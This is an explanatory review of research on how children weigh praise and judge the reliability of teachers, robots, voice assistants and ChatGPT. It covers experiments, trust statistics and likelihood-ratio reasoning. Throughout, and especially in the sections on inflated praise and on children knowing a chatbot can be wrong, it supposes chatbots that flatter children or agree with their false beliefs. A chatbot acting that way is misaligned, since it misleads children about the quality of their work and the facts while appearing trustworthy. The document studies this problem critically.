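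For half of the children, the experimenter then took the envelopes out of the room, came back, and said that each teacher had looked at one of the child's tracings and called it great. When asked which tracing was their best, 29 of these 40 children (72.5%) chose the one that the selective teacher had praised. The other 40 were asked which teacher was trying to be nice, and 33 of them (82.5%) chose the teacher who praised everything. The children in the first group are therefore unlikely to have chosen the selective teacher's envelope because she seemed nicer.

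But when the experimenter also asked the first group about niceness, the children were almost evenly split. Asaba and colleagues suspect that the children's choice of envelope had influenced their answers. The evidence that children distinguish a nice teacher from an informative one therefore comes from comparing two groups, and perhaps few individual children made both judgements.

Children might also have been giving more weight to praise from somebody who rarely gives it. A second experiment, with 24 four-year-olds, ruled this out by replacing the teacher who praised everything with one who praised only the three bad tracings. Both teachers now gave praise equally often, but 18 children (75%) still chose the envelope praised by the selective teacher, who praised only good tracings. Adults who judged another child's hidden tracings chose the selective teacher's more often, 87.2% of the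 time in the first comparison and 90.1% in the second.

The samples are small. With 40 children, a result of 72.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 85%. The Cognitive Development Society's *CDS 2019 Abstract Book* (2019) repeats the findings and notes that the researchers registered their plans for both experiments with children in advance, which makes it less likely that they chose their analysis to suit the data. Asaba's list of *Papers* includes a journal version, but as a manuscript under review. The published result is based on the envelopes chosen by 64 children at a university preschool.

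### How much praise is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a teacher's praise should change a child's mind. It is the chance that the teacher praises good work divided by the chance that she praises bad work. Multiplying the odds that the work is good by this ratio gives the new odds after the praise.

Suppose a child thinks her drawing is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds are 1 to 1. If her teacher praises 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, the ratio of those rates is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. Praise then raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, which is about an 82% chance that the drawing is good. If the teacher praises 95% of both good and bad work, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%. The table adds two other teachers and shows what the child should conclude when a teacher does not praise her drawing.

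| Praises good work | Praises bad work | Likelihood ratio | Chance the work is good after praise | Chance the work is good after no praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% | 0% |

The third teacher rarely praises, but a child learns nothing about quality from her praise because, like the second teacher's, it doesn't depend on quality. The fourth teacher praises generously, yet the child can still learn as much from her praise as from the "yes" of a chatbot that, half the time, agrees regardless of the truth.

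The children with the envelopes may instead have just counted errors, as children seem to do when speakers name familiar objects. Half of Johnny's six tracings were bad, so the teacher who praised everything was wrong about three, the selective teacher about none, and the teacher who praised only bad work about all six. Counting these errors would have led children to the same choices.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing children mostly good work. Suppose eight of ten tracings are good. A teacher who praises all ten makes two errors. A stricter teacher who praises five of the good tracings and neither of the bad ones makes three errors, because she leaves three good tracings unpraised. A child who counts errors should trust the first teacher more, although only the second teacher's praise depends on quality. The difference matters because a chatbot that praises everything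 will usually be right about the drawings of a child who usually draws well.

### Good news is easier to believe

Both teachers called the child's own tracing great, so she never had to choose between praise and criticism. When speakers disagree about whether something is good, children often side with the one who praises it, even if that speaker has been unreliable.

In *Trust in testimony about strangers* (Boseovski, 2012), 109 children aged three to seven watched four short films of people behaving kindly or unkindly, such as by helping to build a sandcastle or wrecking it. After each film, one informant correctly called the person "nice" or "mean", and another said the opposite. The two informants then disagreed about strangers whose behaviour the children had not seen. When the reliable informant called a stranger nice, 75.2% of the children agreed with her. When she called a stranger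 mean, only 38.5% did. Almost half (48.6%) called both strangers nice, while 26.6% agreed with the reliable informant both times.

The children did give the informants' records some weight, since more of them called a stranger nice when the reliable informant had said so (75.2%) than when the unreliable one had (61.4%). They also had a strong expectation that strangers are nice. Twenty-four other children, who heard no testimony, called the strangers nice on 42 of 48 trials, which is odds of 7 to 1. A child who starts with those odds would need evidence more than seven times as likely if the stranger is not nice than if the stranger is nice to conclude that the stranger is not nice. Disbelieving one reliable informant who speaks badly of a stranger is therefore not necessarily wishful thinking. Boseovski adds that some children may have been reluctant to speak badly of anyone.

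The same reasoning applies to a child's view of her own work. Asaba and colleagues cite earlier research showing that children tend to overrate how well they have done. If a girl starts with odds of 7 to 1 that her poster is good and the first teacher in the table doesn't praise it, she should still see about a 47% chance that it is good. If she had started with even odds, the chance would be about 11%.

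Praise can even outweigh a speaker's unpleasant character. In *Trait or testimony*, Croce and Boseovski (2020) told 123 children aged four to eight about a painting they could not see. A nice woman said it looked very bad, and a mean woman said it looked very good. Both had taken many art classes. Judging from the reported statistics, 97 children thought the mean woman was right, and the share rose from 13 of 24 four-year-olds to 23 of 24 eight-year-olds. Eighty children said they would ask the mean woman about another painting, but most would rather have been friends with the nice one.

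Since preschoolers also favoured the nicer of the eagle and bicycle experts, a chatbot that is friendly and full of praise has both advantages.

Neither expertise nor a majority reliably overcomes this preference. In *Role of Expertise, Consensus, and Informational Valence in Children's Performance Judgments*, Boseovski, Marble and Hughes had an expert disagree with one or three non-experts about a child's art or music. The 96 participants, aged four to eight, generally accepted the favourable judgement whichever side it came from. Croce and Boseovski describe an experiment by Boseovski and Thurman in which a zookeeper and a mother figure disagreed about an unfamiliar animal. Children aged three to five relied more on the zookeeper, while six- and seven-year-olds were more likely to believe whoever spoke well of the animal. Children may therefore become less willing to accept criticism from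 an informed source as they grow older, at least up to about eight.

These results are compatible with the tracing experiment. Children could see which of Johnny's tracings were bad, but they could not see the painting or hear the music, so they could not check who was right about them. None of these experiments shows that children will accept a selective teacher's lukewarm verdict on their own work when another teacher calls the same piece great.

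Praising children may also make them more likely to believe a teacher about other things. In *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 169 preschoolers in China an animated film of a boy, Lele, completing four activities, such as building with blocks. One teacher praised him and gave him a present every time, while another only remarked that he had finished. When the teachers later gave different names for unfamiliar objects, the children preferred to ask and believe the one who had rewarded Lele, although the rewards were not evidence that this teacher knew more words.

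This experiment can't show whether children would trust an indiscriminate teacher less, because Lele finished everything he started and the film included no bad work. The presents may also explain part of the effect. In a second study, with 176 other children, one teacher gave only presents and the other only praise. The youngest class had no preference, but on some measures the older classes put more trust in the teacher who gave presents. A chatbot can usually offer only praise, so its advantage may be smaller than that of the teacher in the first study.

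### When praise is inflated

If children believe praise, it can affect what they try next. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Being Called “Incredibly Good” Is Bad for Children* describes 2014 research in which Eddie Brummelman and colleagues had 240 children copy van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. Each child then received a note from a supposed professional painter, containing inflated praise, ordinary praise or none. Inflated praise includes an extra or stronger word, such as "incredibly" in "you're incredibly good at this".

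The children then chose between drawing easy pictures, from which they would not learn much, and difficult ones, on which they might make many mistakes but would learn a lot. After inflated praise, children with low self-esteem were more likely to choose the easy pictures, and children with high self-esteem were more likely to choose the difficult ones. Brummelman suggests that a child with low self-esteem who hears she did incredibly well may think she always has to do that well, and so avoid anything she might fail at.

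Adults tend to give such praise to the children it discourages. In another of the studies, 114 parents gave their own children 12 timed maths exercises. Parents praised their children about six times per session. About a quarter of this praise was inflated, and children with low self-esteem received more inflated praise than the others. If chatbots respond like these parents, a girl who types that her poster is rubbish will get more lavish praise than one who likes hers. Discounting the praise might protect her, because Brummelman's explanation is that the pressure comes from believing it.

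Children often take praise at face value even after failure. *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* (2018) gave 52 young children a story in which a teacher praised an unsuccessful attempt at a puzzle. Compared with a version without feedback, the praise made children feel better and rate the performance more highly, but it lowered their motivation. Twenty-seven children thought the teacher had praised the result because it was good, and 18 thought she had praised the effort. The second interpretation is sensible, and a child who hears "brilliant" as "you worked hard" will be less misled about the quality of her work.

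Children who can compare how a teacher treats different pupils may take inflated praise as a sign of lower ability. In *You did incredibly well!* (2023), 79% of children thought that a pupil who received inflated praise was less smart than one who received modest praise. But 73% thought that the pupil who received inflated praise had worked harder than one who received no praise. A child alone with a chatbot can't make these comparisons because she doesn't see what it writes to anyone else.

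### What a child would need to see

The children could judge the teachers because half of Johnny's tracings were bad and anyone could see which ones. A girl who shows a chatbot only her own posters, and thinks they are all good, can learn how often it praises good work but not how often it praises bad work, so she cannot work out the likelihood ratio.

Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be as selective as the first teacher in the table or as indiscriminate as the second. If it praises a drawing she knows is good, the odds that it is indiscriminate hardly change, because both kinds of teacher usually praise good work (0.95/0.90 is about 1.06). If it praises a drawing she knows is bad, the odds rise to 4.75 to 1 (0.95/0.20), or a chance of about 83%. If it praises a second bad drawing, the chance rises to about 96%. Praise for twenty good drawings alone would raise the chance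 only to about 75%, less than praise for one bad drawing.

She could therefore test the chatbot with a drawing she has made badly on purpose. Like the false statement about spiders, it should look like an honest mistake. Somebody else's work that a teacher has already marked might be better, because she wouldn't have to rely on her own opinion of its quality. If the chatbot calls a friend's poster brilliant, that doesn't show that it praises everything, because the poster may be good. Chatbots' approval of what users do is harder to test this way, because no teacher has marked how a child behaved in, for example, a quarrel with her brother.

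She could also show the chatbot two posters without saying whose they are and ask which is better. If it has to choose, it cannot rate both equally, and she can compare its choice with her teacher's. It should pick the same poster if she reverses their order.

A chatbot that praises everything may still vary its praise, perhaps calling weak posters "a lovely start" and strong ones "brilliant". Its wording would then carry some information. The selective teacher's harshest comment was "okay", and the children who watched her could see that she used it only for bad tracings. A child would likewise have to see which posters the chatbot calls "a lovely start" to learn what the phrase means.

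Specific comments are easier to check. If the chatbot tells the girl she drew the whale's tail upright, like a fish's, when it should lie flat, she can compare her poster with a photograph.

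## Robots and voice assistants that make mistakes

Most of the experiments so far used people or puppets, so applying their findings to a chatbot assumes that children judge devices by the same cues. Researchers have tested this assumption by replacing the human speaker with a robot or voice assistant that makes mistakes. Children keep track of a device's accuracy, but those under about four and a half seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a device's.

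### One informant at a time

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched either a woman or a small humanoid robot called NAO name familiar objects, such as a ball or a book. The informant named these objects correctly for some children and incorrectly for others. The informant then named unfamiliar objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted the names. According to *Robots vs. humans*, the university's account of the study, the woman copied the robot's movements to keep the comparison fair. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions so that the child would not feel pressured to agree with the informant.

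Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. Those younger than the median age of 4.58 years trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate woman, while older children distrusted both about equally. *Do children really have a trust bias?*, an earlier conference abstract by Li and Yow apparently about the same children, reports lower trust in the inaccurate robot across the whole sample. Dividing 120 children by informant, accuracy and age leaves only about 15 in each group, so the age at which the difference disappears is uncertain.

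In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang used a similar design with 180 Chinese preschoolers, who averaged four years and one month old. They added a voice assistant, which made six groups of about 30 children. The children accepted or rejected new names from the voice assistant and the robot depending on how accurate each had been, but they generally trusted the human even after she had been wrong.

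These results are more consistent than they first appear. Judging by the spread of ages, about four in five of Geng and colleagues' participants were younger than 4.58 years, which puts them in the same age range as Li and Yow's younger group. That group was also lenient towards the human.

One possible reason for the leniency is that young children have known many people who were usually right, so a few mistakes by a stranger matter little to them. A child who has never met a robot can judge it only by its mistakes. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, and *Robots vs. humans* suggests that children who spend more time with smart machines may come to see them as reliable. If so, a child who has used a chatbot for months may be as lenient towards it as towards a person.

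### A robot against a person

In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), Stower, Kappas and Sommer had 111 children aged three to six choose between a human and a robot. Each child watched videos in which both named familiar objects accurately, only the human did, or only the robot did. According to Dolan's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (2024), the children were then asked which one they would ask about new objects and whose answers they would accept. They also said which they would prefer as a friend, as a teacher, or to tell a secret to.

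Children generally sided with whichever informant had been accurate. When both had been accurate, they leaned towards the robot, younger children more than older ones. They also tended to prefer the robot as a companion.

This seems to contradict Li and Yow, whose younger participants were kinder to the human, but only when the human had made mistakes. Those children also never had to choose between two informants. A child who accepts everything an accurate robot and an accurate woman tell her will appear to have no preference until the two disagree. When children then have to choose, a slight liking for the robot can lead a clear majority to pick it. The liking may also wear off, since Dolan notes that the robots' novelty could have biased the children.

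The youngest children do not always prefer a robot with a better record than a human. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises an experiment in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot over an incompetent human, but three-year-olds had no preference. The results were similar for a humanoid robot and a truck-shaped one. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports a similar change with age when the informants did not speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy, but hesitated to side with an accurate robot against an inaccurate human.

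The three-year-olds in Stower and colleagues' study could have hesitated in the same way without it showing in the overall result. That would not explain why the younger children in the study favoured the robot more than the older ones did. I would not put much weight on that trend, because about 37 children watched each pair of informants and their ages ranged from three to six.

### Losing trust one mistake at a time

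Outside the laboratory, a device is usually right at first and wrong later. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues reproduced this pattern in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (2024), using an online word game with 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults. The player's partner, shown on video, was either the robot NAO or a woman.

In each of eight rounds, the player saw a strange object and three made-up names. The partner picked a name, the player picked one, and the game showed who was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, some partners admitted it ("oops I made a mistake"), some also apologised, and some gloated ("haha I told you the wrong one").

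The table shows how often players chose the partner's name. The ranges cover the different partners and reactions. A player who guessed would choose the partner's name 33% of the time.

| When the player chose | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| First round, before any results | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| After one mistake | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two mistakes | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three mistakes | 11–25% | 32–46% |

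Most children followed a partner they knew nothing about, and most still did after one mistake. They usually stopped following after two mistakes, especially when a woman had misled them on purpose. Those cases produced the lowest figures in the table. Adults lost less trust than six- and seven-year-olds did.

Overall, children trusted Flanagan and colleagues' robot about as much as the woman. This robot had given four correct answers before its first mistake, whereas Li and Yow's inaccurate robot had never been right. Starting out accurate may therefore keep young children from judging a robot more harshly than a person, though Flanagan and colleagues' participants were also older on average than Li and Yow's.

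Apologies helped the robot more than the woman. The odds that six- and seven-year-olds would follow an informant that had made mistakes and apologized were about 3.3 times as high for the robot as for the woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children took the woman's apology as good manners and the robot's as sincere. The finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.

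Children also associate trustworthy chatbots with admitting and correcting mistakes, according to *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026). This association could mislead a girl whose chatbot correctly tells her that whales are mammals and then apologises for saying so, because she would take the apology as an honest admission of a mistake.

In *Shall I Trust You?* (2020), Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues looked at whether children regain trust after losing it. Ninety-four Italian children aged three, five, seven or nine played a live game with the robot NAO or an adult. The partner guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, and then the child guessed. The partner guessed right until the child had followed its guess three times in a row, then wrong until the child had gone against its guess three times in a row, and then right again. Each phase lasted at most ten rounds.

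Children treated the robot and the adult much alike, although three-year-olds tended to trust the adult more and seven-year-olds the robot. The measure is crude, because a child who ignored the partner and picked boxes at random would still follow it three times in a row within ten rounds about half the time.

### What children think a device is

Children can learn from a robot without mistaking it for a living thing. In the experiment with the competent robot, the researchers asked children what was inside robots and unfamiliar animals. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* reports that three-year-olds said robots had both biological and mechanical parts, while five-year-olds mostly chose mechanical ones. The five-year-olds, unlike the three-year-olds, preferred to learn from the robot.

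It is less clear whether children must believe a robot has a mind before they trust it. Researchers quoted by the British Psychological Society say that a critical factor in young children's trust in social robots is "psychological agency", roughly the ability to think and to know good from bad. Geng and colleagues found that beliefs about agency explained some of the variation in children's trust in voice assistants and humans. But the children in Di Dio and colleagues' study trusted the robot about as much as the adult, even though they credited it with much less of a mind. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, children trusted the robot more if they thought it knew the answers to many questions, but not if they thought it could think.

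These studies only measured what children already believed. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) changed those beliefs by describing robots differently, though the robots looked the same except for their colour. They ran three studies with 287 children aged six to nine. The "Mind" robot could remember things, make choices and talk to others. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew "what's nice and what's mean". The "Body" robot could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and a fourth robot could do none of these things.

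In one of the studies, the experimenter also told 96 children what each robot could not do and checked that they understood. The children then rated the robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| Robot | How nice | How smart | Want to learn from it | Want to be its friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Heart | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Body | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
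| None of these abilities | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

The children thought the feeling robot was the nicest and the thinking robot the smartest, and they most wanted to learn from the thinking robot. To test whether such views affect which robot children believe, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi had 48 other children hear two robots give different names for an unfamiliar object. Children aged about seven and a half or older believed the thinking robot over the feeling robot more often than chance, at an estimated rate of at least 63%. Younger children had no reliable preference. Another 48 children chose which robot's example to follow when sharing toys, stickers and cookies, and they favoured neither the thinking robot nor the feeling one.

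Preschoolers in the experiment with the eagle and bicycle experts often believed the nicer man even when he knew less about the subject. Being nice did not help the feeling robot in the same way, perhaps because these children were older. But the descriptions in the test with unfamiliar objects were shorter and did not say that the feeling robot couldn't think, so some children may have assumed that it could. None of the robots combined thought and feeling, as a chatbot can appear to do when it answers a child's questions and tells her that it cares about her.

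How closely children examine a device's answers may also depend on what they think the device is. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* compared teachers with voice assistants. Children were more likely to trust a teacher's scientific explanations when the explanations were not circular. The researchers suggest that children may see voice assistants as tools for getting information, and may judge their explanations less critically.

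### Going along with three robots

A group of robots can lead some children to give an answer they can see is wrong. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In Asch's original study, participants gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time.

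Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 of them alone and 22 with three NAO robots. The robots answered aloud before the child did. In 12 of the 18 rounds they all chose the same wrong line, and in the other six they were right.

According to the University of Plymouth, children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, and 74% of the wrong answers matched the robots'. About half would have matched by chance, since there were two wrong lines to choose from. These scores work out to about three mistakes per child over the 12 rounds in which the robots were wrong, two of them the same as the robots', compared with one or two for a child working alone. Children did not do worse in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

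Sixty adults did the same task alone, with three robots, or with three people who gave wrong answers on purpose. The three people made the adults less accurate, and 83% of the adults' mistakes in that group matched the wrong answers they had heard. The robots had no reliable effect on adults.

The children may have been deferring to the experimenter, who treated the robots like ordinary participants, making eye contact with them and calling them Snap, Crackle and Pop. The robots also sometimes looked at the child after answering. Vollmer and colleagues intended this as social pressure, and a chatbot on a screen cannot do it in the same way. No child did the task with three other children, so the experiment cannot show whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates.

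### Mistakes planned in advance

All of these devices followed scripts, and none changed its answers to match the child's opinion. Di Dio and colleagues' robot came closest to responding to the child, because it started making mistakes only after she had followed it or the phase had ended. But it always guessed first, so it could not repeat her guess.

In the last four rounds of Flanagan and colleagues' experiment, the game counted both of the names the partner had not chosen as correct. If a child rejected the partner's name, the game, rather than her partner, therefore always confirmed her answer. The researchers did not ask what she thought of the game. They could test an agreeable robot by having the child answer first and the robot repeat her answer, then checking whether she follows the robot's answers on new objects.

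Children judge devices by their record, and young children's strictness about mistakes protects them from a robot that calls a ball a book. But it could also turn them against a chatbot that corrects them, because an honest informant can look unreliable to a child when it disagrees with her, as the earlier comparison with a copier showed. If children under about four and a half are less forgiving of devices than of people, an honest chatbot may lose more of their trust by disagreeing with them than an honest teacher would.

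Children probably would not lose trust in a chatbot that always agrees as quickly as they lost trust in their partner in the word game, where they found out immediately when the partner was wrong. A chatbot that agrees with a child about whales gives no such signal. Vollmer and colleagues' experiment also does not show how children respond to agreement, because the robots contradicted what the children could see. It does suggest that a device can sometimes change a seven- to nine-year-old's answer, which would be useful if the device were correcting a mistake.

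Children may also be slow to suspect that a device is telling them what they want to hear. In Stower and colleagues' study, children tended to pick the inaccurate human as the one who did things on purpose, but not the inaccurate robot.

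## Children choosing between a parent and ChatGPT

The robots and voice assistants in those experiments followed scripts, and the human informants were strangers to the child. At home, a child is more likely to choose between a parent and a chatbot that composes its own answers. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues studied this choice with six- and eight-year-olds in Uppsala, Sweden, and published the results in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. The children preferred ChatGPT for questions about facts and about other people, but their parent for questions about their own lives.

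### Twenty-one questions

SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) reports that each of the 70 children, 35 of each age, first chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes in voice mode, and then saw a short demonstration of what it could do. The researchers had given ChatGPT the child's name and interests.

For each of 21 questions, the child then chose whether to ask ChatGPT on an iPad or her parent, who was waiting by a phone in a nearby room. Only the chosen one answered. Seven questions were about facts, such as how far away the Moon is, and seven were about the child's own life, such as her first word. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. The researchers muted the microphones between turns, so a child could choose ChatGPT over her parent without the parent knowing.

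Scores for each type of question ran from −7 (the child always chose the parent) to +7 (the child always chose ChatGPT). The table also shows the average scores as the share of questions for which children chose ChatGPT, assuming every child made all seven choices.

| Questions about | Age 6, score | Age 6, asked ChatGPT | Age 8, score | Age 8, asked ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 | 66% | 2.09 | 65% |
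| Other people | 2.74 | 70% | 2.83 | 70% |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | 31% | −4.26 | 20% |

About a third of the factual questions went to the parent. Scores were slightly higher for questions about other people than for facts, but the difference was not reliable. Astor and colleagues had predicted the results for facts and for the child's own life, but made no prediction about other people. Children might have thought that only a person can explain feelings, or that such questions have right answers that can be looked up. Their choices fit the second idea better, but nobody asked them for their reasons.

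ChatGPT had some advantages unrelated to its knowledge. The children had just spent several minutes getting used to it, and talking to it may have been more novel than talking to their parent. Novelty cannot explain all their choices, because they still took most questions about their own lives to the parent, but it could explain a modest lead for ChatGPT on the other questions. Astor and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also note that they used one AI system, recruited a fairly uniform group of families from one university city, and tested the two age groups at different times.

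The experiment recorded only whom the children asked, not whose answer they would have accepted if ChatGPT and the parent had disagreed. The children also had no reason to tell ChatGPT what they thought the answer was, so it had little to agree with.

A girl who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with her brother gives it only her side. Her mother knows the brother and may have seen the quarrel. The Uppsala results don't show whether the girl would ask ChatGPT or her mother, because her question is about both another person and her own life. If ChatGPT wrongly agreed with her, she would find the mistake hard to detect because, as Astor and colleagues note, questions about people often have no single answer that anyone can check.

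### Knowing that a chatbot can be wrong

According to SmarterArticles, 82% of the children said ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds. Yet when the researchers asked who knows the most about things, 51% chose the AI, 23% chose their parents and 26% said both knew the same amount. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds chose a parent. One child said that the AI knew more about everything, but "my mom knows more about me".

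Astor and colleagues call this a "developmental paradox", because the older children were more aware that the AI could be wrong and also rated it more highly compared with their parents. But the two beliefs are compatible, since a child can think that ChatGPT sometimes gets the distance to the Moon wrong and that her father would get it wrong more often.

A child can also know that a chatbot makes mistakes without knowing which mistakes it makes. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on one yes-or-no question in ten, and a child is as likely to be right as wrong. The first chatbot makes its mistakes at random. The second answers correctly except that it agrees with 20% of her false beliefs. She is 90% likely to be right when the first chatbot agrees with her, but only 83% likely when the second does. If the second disagrees with her, she is certainly wrong.

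Suppose two chatbots have the same overall error rate, but the second confirms twice as many of a child's mistaken beliefs. A child who has learned only that "AI can make mistakes" would treat the two alike. To discount the second chatbot's agreement, she would have to know that its mistakes tend to favour her own opinion, and the Uppsala researchers did not ask about that. One six-year-old did attribute a motive to ChatGPT, saying "he just lied", but a child who suspects a chatbot of lying may not suspect it of trying to please her.

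### Asking for advice outside the laboratory

Older children often take personal questions to chatbots. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, distinguishes AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies present as tools, from AI companions such as Character.AI, which they present as sources of friendship and emotional support. In *Talking to machines* (2026), eSafety adds that the boundary is blurring because both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation. It surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and found that 78% had used an assistant and 8% a companion.

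In *Who's Raising Our Children*, Leaver (2026) reports that 54% of the children surveyed had used AI for personal or social reasons. The report also says that 33% had asked for advice about what to do in a particular situation, 33% about physical health and 20% about mental health. Leaver's wording suggests that these are percentages of the 54%, which would mean that about 18% of all the children had asked a chatbot for advice about a particular situation. Most of those who discussed personal issues had first gone to the chatbot for something else, such as homework.

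A child may therefore come to trust a chatbot on questions she can partly check, and then rely on it for advice she cannot check. The survey does not show that this happens, because it measured use, and a child may ask for advice without following it. A British survey by Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation, provides closer evidence. *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go to for millions of children* states that 40% of children who had used chatbots had no concerns about following their advice, and another 36% were not sure whether they should be concerned.

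Children seem more cautious when the question is about their own health and a person is available. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 to choose between pairs of informants for such questions. A doctor was preferred to a chatbot by 98% of the children and to "a grownup" by 96%, while 60% chose the grownup over the chatbot. With a sample of this size, the true figure for that last choice could plausibly be from 51% to 69%, so adults without medical training had only a modest advantage over the chatbot.

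When the children explained their choice between a grownup and a chatbot, 38% of their reasons were about the source's credibility, 29% were about technology, and 19% were about how comfortable they would be with the person. Some recognised that a chatbot is fast and may be accurate, but said it cannot have experiences or empathise.

This result fits the Uppsala children's preference for their parents on personal matters. It also suggests that a child's trust depends on the alternative, because 40% preferred the chatbot to a grownup, but almost all chose a doctor over the chatbot. But the choices were hypothetical. The children received no answers, so they could not reject a bad one. Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025), in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, described a plan for a more direct test, in which 216 children of the same ages would judge the reliability of responses to health questions.

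### When the parent is in the room

The Uppsala parents were only voices on a phone, which may have reduced their usual influence. *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* (Xu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared three partners in a storytelling task with 119 children aged four to eight: a generative AI heard through a speaker, a person in the room, and a hidden person heard through a speaker. Children clearly distinguished the AI from the visible person in how they talked to it and what they thought of it. The differences between the AI and the hidden person were subtler, and children judged how human these two were by their words and tone of voice.

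Xu and colleagues studied whether children perceive a mind, which is different from whether they trust an answer. Still, children may be more likely to choose a parent over ChatGPT when they can see the parent than when the parent is on the phone, especially since three-year-olds in an earlier experiment were more easily misled by a speaker they could see.

A parent can also sit with the child while she uses a chatbot. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 five- and six-year-olds made up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child had one session with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both. Only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before.

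Of the 19 children who named a favourite session, eight chose the one with Fluffo alone, seven the one with both Fluffo and their parent, and four the one with their parent alone. When Kim and colleagues asked 20 children whom they would like to tell a story with next time, ten chose both. Children also rated Fluffo highly on abilities such as understanding and learning, giving it an average of 4.44 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.85 for their parent. The gap was larger for feelings, at 3.57 against 4.86.

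The researchers also recorded activity in an area at the front of the brain that people use when thinking about other minds. Children who more strongly believed that Fluffo could see and hear showed more activity there when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent was present (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that parents helped children make sense of Fluffo, so the children had less to work out themselves. But the brain results come from at most 18 children, and the session with both a parent and Fluffo always came last, so the children may have been used to Fluffo by then.

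If a parent's presence does help, it is probably because the parent says something. Children took about four and a half times as many conversational turns per minute with a parent as with Fluffo. When all three were together, the rate was no higher than with Fluffo alone. The rates with Fluffo may have been lower partly because it told whole stories and a researcher had to approve each reply before the child heard it. But a parent who stays silent when a chatbot calls whales fish does not protect the child from the mistake, and the child may take the silence as agreement. Kim and colleagues did not test whether parents corrected Fluffo or whether children believed it.

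### What children want when they build a chatbot

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, 115 elementary, middle and high school students built 119 chatbots of their own, using settings with three levels. The "assertiveness" setting determined how the chatbot responded when the user disagreed with it. At the lowest level the chatbot gave way, and at the highest it held its position unless the user showed it a source that contradicted its claim.

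The age groups did not differ reliably in how assertive they made their chatbots. One high school student described telling a chatbot that it had made a false statement. The chatbot was "kind of stubborn" when assertiveness and confidence were set high, but with both set to the middle, it accepted the correction and switched to the right answer. The student sensibly preferred a chatbot that can be corrected, but described trying this only when the chatbot was wrong. A chatbot that accepts every correction, including mistaken ones, would pass the same test.

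Elementary and middle school students made their chatbots sound more confident (averaging 2.68 and 2.62 out of 3) than high school students did (2.29). High school students put more emphasis on transparency, or having the chatbot explain its limits. The groups attended different workshops, so these differences may not be due to age.

Middle school students built 34 chatbots for hobbies and entertainment, and made some of them unreliable on purpose. Five gave wrong answers, and five gave nonsense or went off topic. One student built an unreliable chatbot and a science chatbot, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do.

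By that standard, a chatbot meant to be supportive would be trustworthy if it always agreed. A child who says she trusts it may mean that it behaves as she expects, that it is nice to her, or that she believes what it tells her. To learn whether she believes it, researchers should therefore watch what she does with its answers as well as ask whether she trusts it.

Questionnaires designed for adults may not solve this problem. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) found that adult scales had limitations when used with children. They developed a questionnaire for children, starting with a sample of 289 and checking its structure with 85 of them. Such a questionnaire could supplement a behavioural test, but its items appear to measure a single general trust, so it could not separate believing a chatbot's answers from liking the chatbot.

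### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing children who use a chatbot set to agree with them with children who use one set to disagree. The study of chatbot building suggests letting children test a "nice" chatbot that gives wrong answers against a "cold" one that gives correct answers, but the researchers did not run this test. The two chatbots would also differ in both tone and accuracy, so the test could not show which mattered.

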